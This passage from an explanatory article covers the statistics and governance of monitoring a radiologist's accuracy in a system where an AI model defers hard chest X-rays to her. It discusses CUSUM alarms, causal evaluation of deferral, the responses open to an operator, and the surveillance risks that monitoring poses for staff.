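| A fall from 88% to 75% | 48 | 1,600 |
| A fall from 88% to 83% | 290 | 9,700 |
| That an expert who is right on 70% is worse than a model at 75% | 480 | 16,000 |

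With 27 films, the alarm would sound at seven or more misreadings. The chance of a false alarm would be about 4%, and the chance of detecting the fall about 74%. These differ slightly from the targets because misreadings come in whole numbers.

Detecting the fall to 83% takes over ten times as many films as detecting the fall to 70%. The fall to 83% wouldn't change the routing, because she would still read hard films better than the model. An operator can therefore ignore it if the only aim is to keep the routing up to date, but not if the operator is responsible for the quality of her work.

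In the last row, noticing that she has changed takes 27 films, but showing to the same standard that the model is now the better reader takes about 480. Collecting that many results would normally take 16,000 films, but once the first alarm sounds, the operator can verify every hard film for a while and get them within 1,600 films. It can also change the routing temporarily on weaker evidence, as long as she keeps reading some of the films as a check.

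### Watching for a change as results arrive

The operator usually doesn't know when to run the test. If it repeats a test at the 5% significance level after every new result, it will eventually get a false alarm from an expert who hasn't changed. Sequential methods instead set the alarm threshold according to how often the operator can tolerate a false alarm.

A simple sequential method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For a fall from 88% to 70%, the score starts at zero, goes up by 4 for each film she misreads and down by 1 for each she reads correctly, and never drops below zero. The ratio of 4 to 1 comes from how strongly each result favours 70% over 88%:

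$$\ln\frac{0.30}{0.12}\approx0.92,\qquad \ln\frac{0.70}{0.88}\approx-0.23$$

If the alarm is set at 16, an expert who stays at 88% triggers it about once every 550 verified films. One who has fallen to 70% triggers it after about 27 films on average, and one who has fallen to 83% after about 130.

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) develops a CUSUM that controls false alarms even if the algorithm, or the way clinicians use it, changes over time. Treatment complicates monitoring because when a doctor acts on a correct warning and prevents the illness, the warning looks wrong. The paper gives conditions under which an operator can ignore this problem, but it assumes that patients' outcomes are known immediately.

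A delay in learning outcomes can do more harm than a slow test. Suppose the service reads 1,000 films a month and learns each true diagnosis six months later. If the weaker replacement arrives, the team makes about 324 extra errors before the first result on her work comes in. Better routing would have avoided 90 of them.

A colleague's second reading is available within days, but it's a less reliable measure of the radiologist's accuracy. If the colleague is right on 88% of hard films and the two make mistakes independently, a fall in the radiologist's accuracy from 88% to 70% lowers their agreement only from 79% to 65%. Detecting that takes about 62 films instead of 27. If they tend to misread the same films, agreement will be higher than this and will be weaker evidence that either is right.

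Changes in behaviour show up even sooner. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) tests a program that places imaginary bets on what the next records will look like. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so a large profit is evidence of a change. The test, at the University of California, San Francisco, used AI-drafted notes and clinicians' edits to them from around the date of a software update. Monitors that learned what to look for detected the change much faster than fixed ones. After the update, the drafts were shorter and clinicians removed redundant text less often. An operator could monitor a radiologist's reading times and overrides in the same way. Behaviour can change without accuracy falling, so an alarm would only be a reason to verify more of her films.

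### What does deferring achieve?

To find out whether deferring to an expert helps, the operator has to compare the results with what would have happened if the model had decided the same cases. The expert's accuracy alone doesn't show this. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) sets out two ways to make this comparison.

If the operator can run the model on the deferred cases, the comparison is direct. The effect of deferring is the expert's accuracy on those cases minus the model's:

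$$\tau=P(m=y\mid \text{deferred})-P(h(x)=y\mid \text{deferred})$$

In the X-ray service, $\tau$ is 88% minus 75%, or 13 points. The more common comparison, between the team's accuracy and the model's, gives only 3.9 points because it averages the effect over all the films, including the 700 that nobody deferred. With the weaker replacement, $\tau$ is −5 points.

Palomba and colleagues calculated this effect on existing datasets. When the model kept 80% of the chest X-rays, deferring the rest raised accuracy on the deferred films by about 21 points. The gain was 26 points for men, but smaller and not significantly different from zero for women. The test set held fewer than 900 films, so the women's result may reflect small numbers. On galaxy images, deferring made the answers worse unless the model kept most of the images. The human answers came from existing annotations, so the results don't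 include people's reactions to deferral.

Sometimes the model's answers on deferred cases aren't available, for example because a vendor won't release them to an outside auditor. The second method then compares cases just either side of the deferral cutoff. Two films with nearly the same deferral score should be about equally difficult, but the expert reads one and the model reads the other. If $k$ is the score and $\kappa$ the cutoff,

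$$\tau_{\text{cutoff}}=\lim_{k\downarrow\kappa}P(\text{right}\mid k)-\lim_{k\uparrow\kappa}P(\text{right}\mid k)$$

Suppose the expert gets 76% of the films just above the cutoff right, and the model gets 82% of those just below it. The effect of deferring is −6 points, so the policy is deferring too much. A positive effect would mean it should defer more. The best cutoff is where the effect is zero or, if the expert's time is limited, where it equals her lead over the model on the last film she has time for.

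The comparison is valid only if the cases on the two sides of the cutoff are otherwise alike. They may differ if staff can influence the score, say by adding a note to the request so that a radiologist will see the film. Palomba and colleagues recommend checking whether cases pile up on one side of the cutoff, whether patients' characteristics change abruptly there, and whether the method also finds effects at made-up cutoffs where there should be none. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the comparison is valid.

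The method also uses only the few cases close to the cutoff. Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 90% takes about 155 verified films on each side of it. If the films close enough to the cutoff make up 2% of the total on each side, the service has to read about 7,700 films to collect them. Partly for this reason, many of the effects that Palomba and colleagues estimated on real data were not significant. A comparison at the cutoff also can't show whether the expert has got worse at the hardest films or better at the easiest, so it doesn't replace the random checks.

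### Which response fits which evidence?

Before changing the routing, the operator should find out whether the expert's skill has changed or her use of the AI has. Gan and Gan propose testing people with and without it. In their model, if a person makes full use of an AI's score and the two have independent evidence,

$$d'^2_{\text{together}}=d'^2_{\text{person alone}}+d'^2_{\text{AI alone}}$$

A person with a $d'$ of 1.65 and an AI with 2.5 should reach about 3.0 together. If she still does as well as ever alone but together they fall well short of this, she may be relying on the AI too much, or the two may be using the same evidence. Hiding the AI's score until she has answered would then take less effort than any change to the routing.

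If her accuracy really has changed, there are five main responses, listed here from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Response | Evidence that calls for it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cutoff | The effect at the cutoff is too high or too low, but the ranking of cases still looks right | No training |
| Update the expert's accuracy estimate | One person has changed on a type of case the policy already distinguishes | A few dozen verified answers or more |
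| Retrain the policy | Her errors follow a pattern that the policy can't represent | Verified answers on randomly chosen cases of every type |
| Retrain the model | The model is weak on cases that no available expert reads well | New training data and a full test |
| Suspend deferral | The team does worse than the model or the staff alone, or serious errors have no known cause | Acceptance of the model's errors, or enough staff to decide everything |

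Moving the cutoff is enough when an expert has become worse by a similar amount on every case. In the example where her lead varies from 0 to 26 points, a 10-point fall on every hard film leaves the films in the same order, so raising the cutoff by 10 points recovers the whole avoidable loss of 5.8 films per thousand.

It can't help if the order has changed. Suppose she still reads 88% of one half of the hard films correctly but only 66% of the other half, which show subtle fractures. Her average is 77%, still above the model's 75%, so a policy with a single estimate for hard films would keep sending her all of them. A retrained policy that recognised the fractures would leave those films to the model and gain 13 or 14 correct readings per thousand films. Leitão and colleagues warned that a deferral policy can't learn this from the records it generates itself. The blind checks are meant to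 provide the missing data.

Retraining the model is the right response when rerouting cases wouldn't improve results, for example when joint training has left the model weak on films that a new expert also reads badly. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing a changed system with the old one on cases that weren't used in its development, with assessors who don't know which system produced each answer.

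The most expensive response may have to come first. With the weaker replacement, the model alone is more accurate than the team, so the X-ray service could let the model decide everything while it works out what went wrong. Returning every case to people is harder, because they need to have kept the skill. Gan and Gan give an example in which staff lose 10% of their ability each month, and training takes four months to have any effect. To stay above the required level until then, they must start 37% above it. (The example uses unspecified periods, and months are only one possibility.)

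None of these responses makes the expert herself more accurate, but required practice might. According to Gan and Gan, American rules require nuclear reactor operators to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter to stay active, and anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Gan and Gan suggest a similar arrangement for people who check AI, with a minimum amount of unaided work and regular tests. A hospital could apply it to a radiologist back from long leave, setting the minimum by test results as well as hours.

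The operator should choose its thresholds for detecting and responding to a change before it sees the results, because afterwards it could find a reason to keep a system it has paid for. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for statistical criteria for intervention, to reduce reliance on subjective judgement.

### When accuracy records become surveillance

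If a record is detailed enough to show that an expert tires after 60 films, her employer could use it against her, so Mou and colleagues recommend limiting its use. They also point out that relying less on an expert sends more cases to the model, which reduces human oversight when the model may be wrong too. They argue that experts should remain able to override the model.

Using the records to judge individuals would often be unfair. Suppose a department has 20 radiologists who are all still right on 88% of hard films, and it verifies 27 films from each. There is about a 52% chance that at least one will make seven or more errors and set off the alarm. Comparing individuals would also penalise those who receive the hardest cases.

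Monitoring could also distort the measurements. A radiologist who expects a reprimand for each missed cancer can protect herself by calling more films abnormal, and one who fears losing cases to the model has a reason to hide her fatigue. The policy would then learn from behaviour caused by the monitoring.

A hospital can reduce these risks by keeping individual results away from line managers, showing them to the radiologist first, and deleting them once they are too old to be useful for routing. But it can't honestly promise to use them only for routing. If the checks suggest that a radiologist is missing a third of cancers, the hospital has to protect her patients, including those she sees outside the deferral system. It could agree with its staff in advance that an alarm by itself will lead only to more verification, and that it will review the radiologist only if a second, independent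 set of cases confirms the result.
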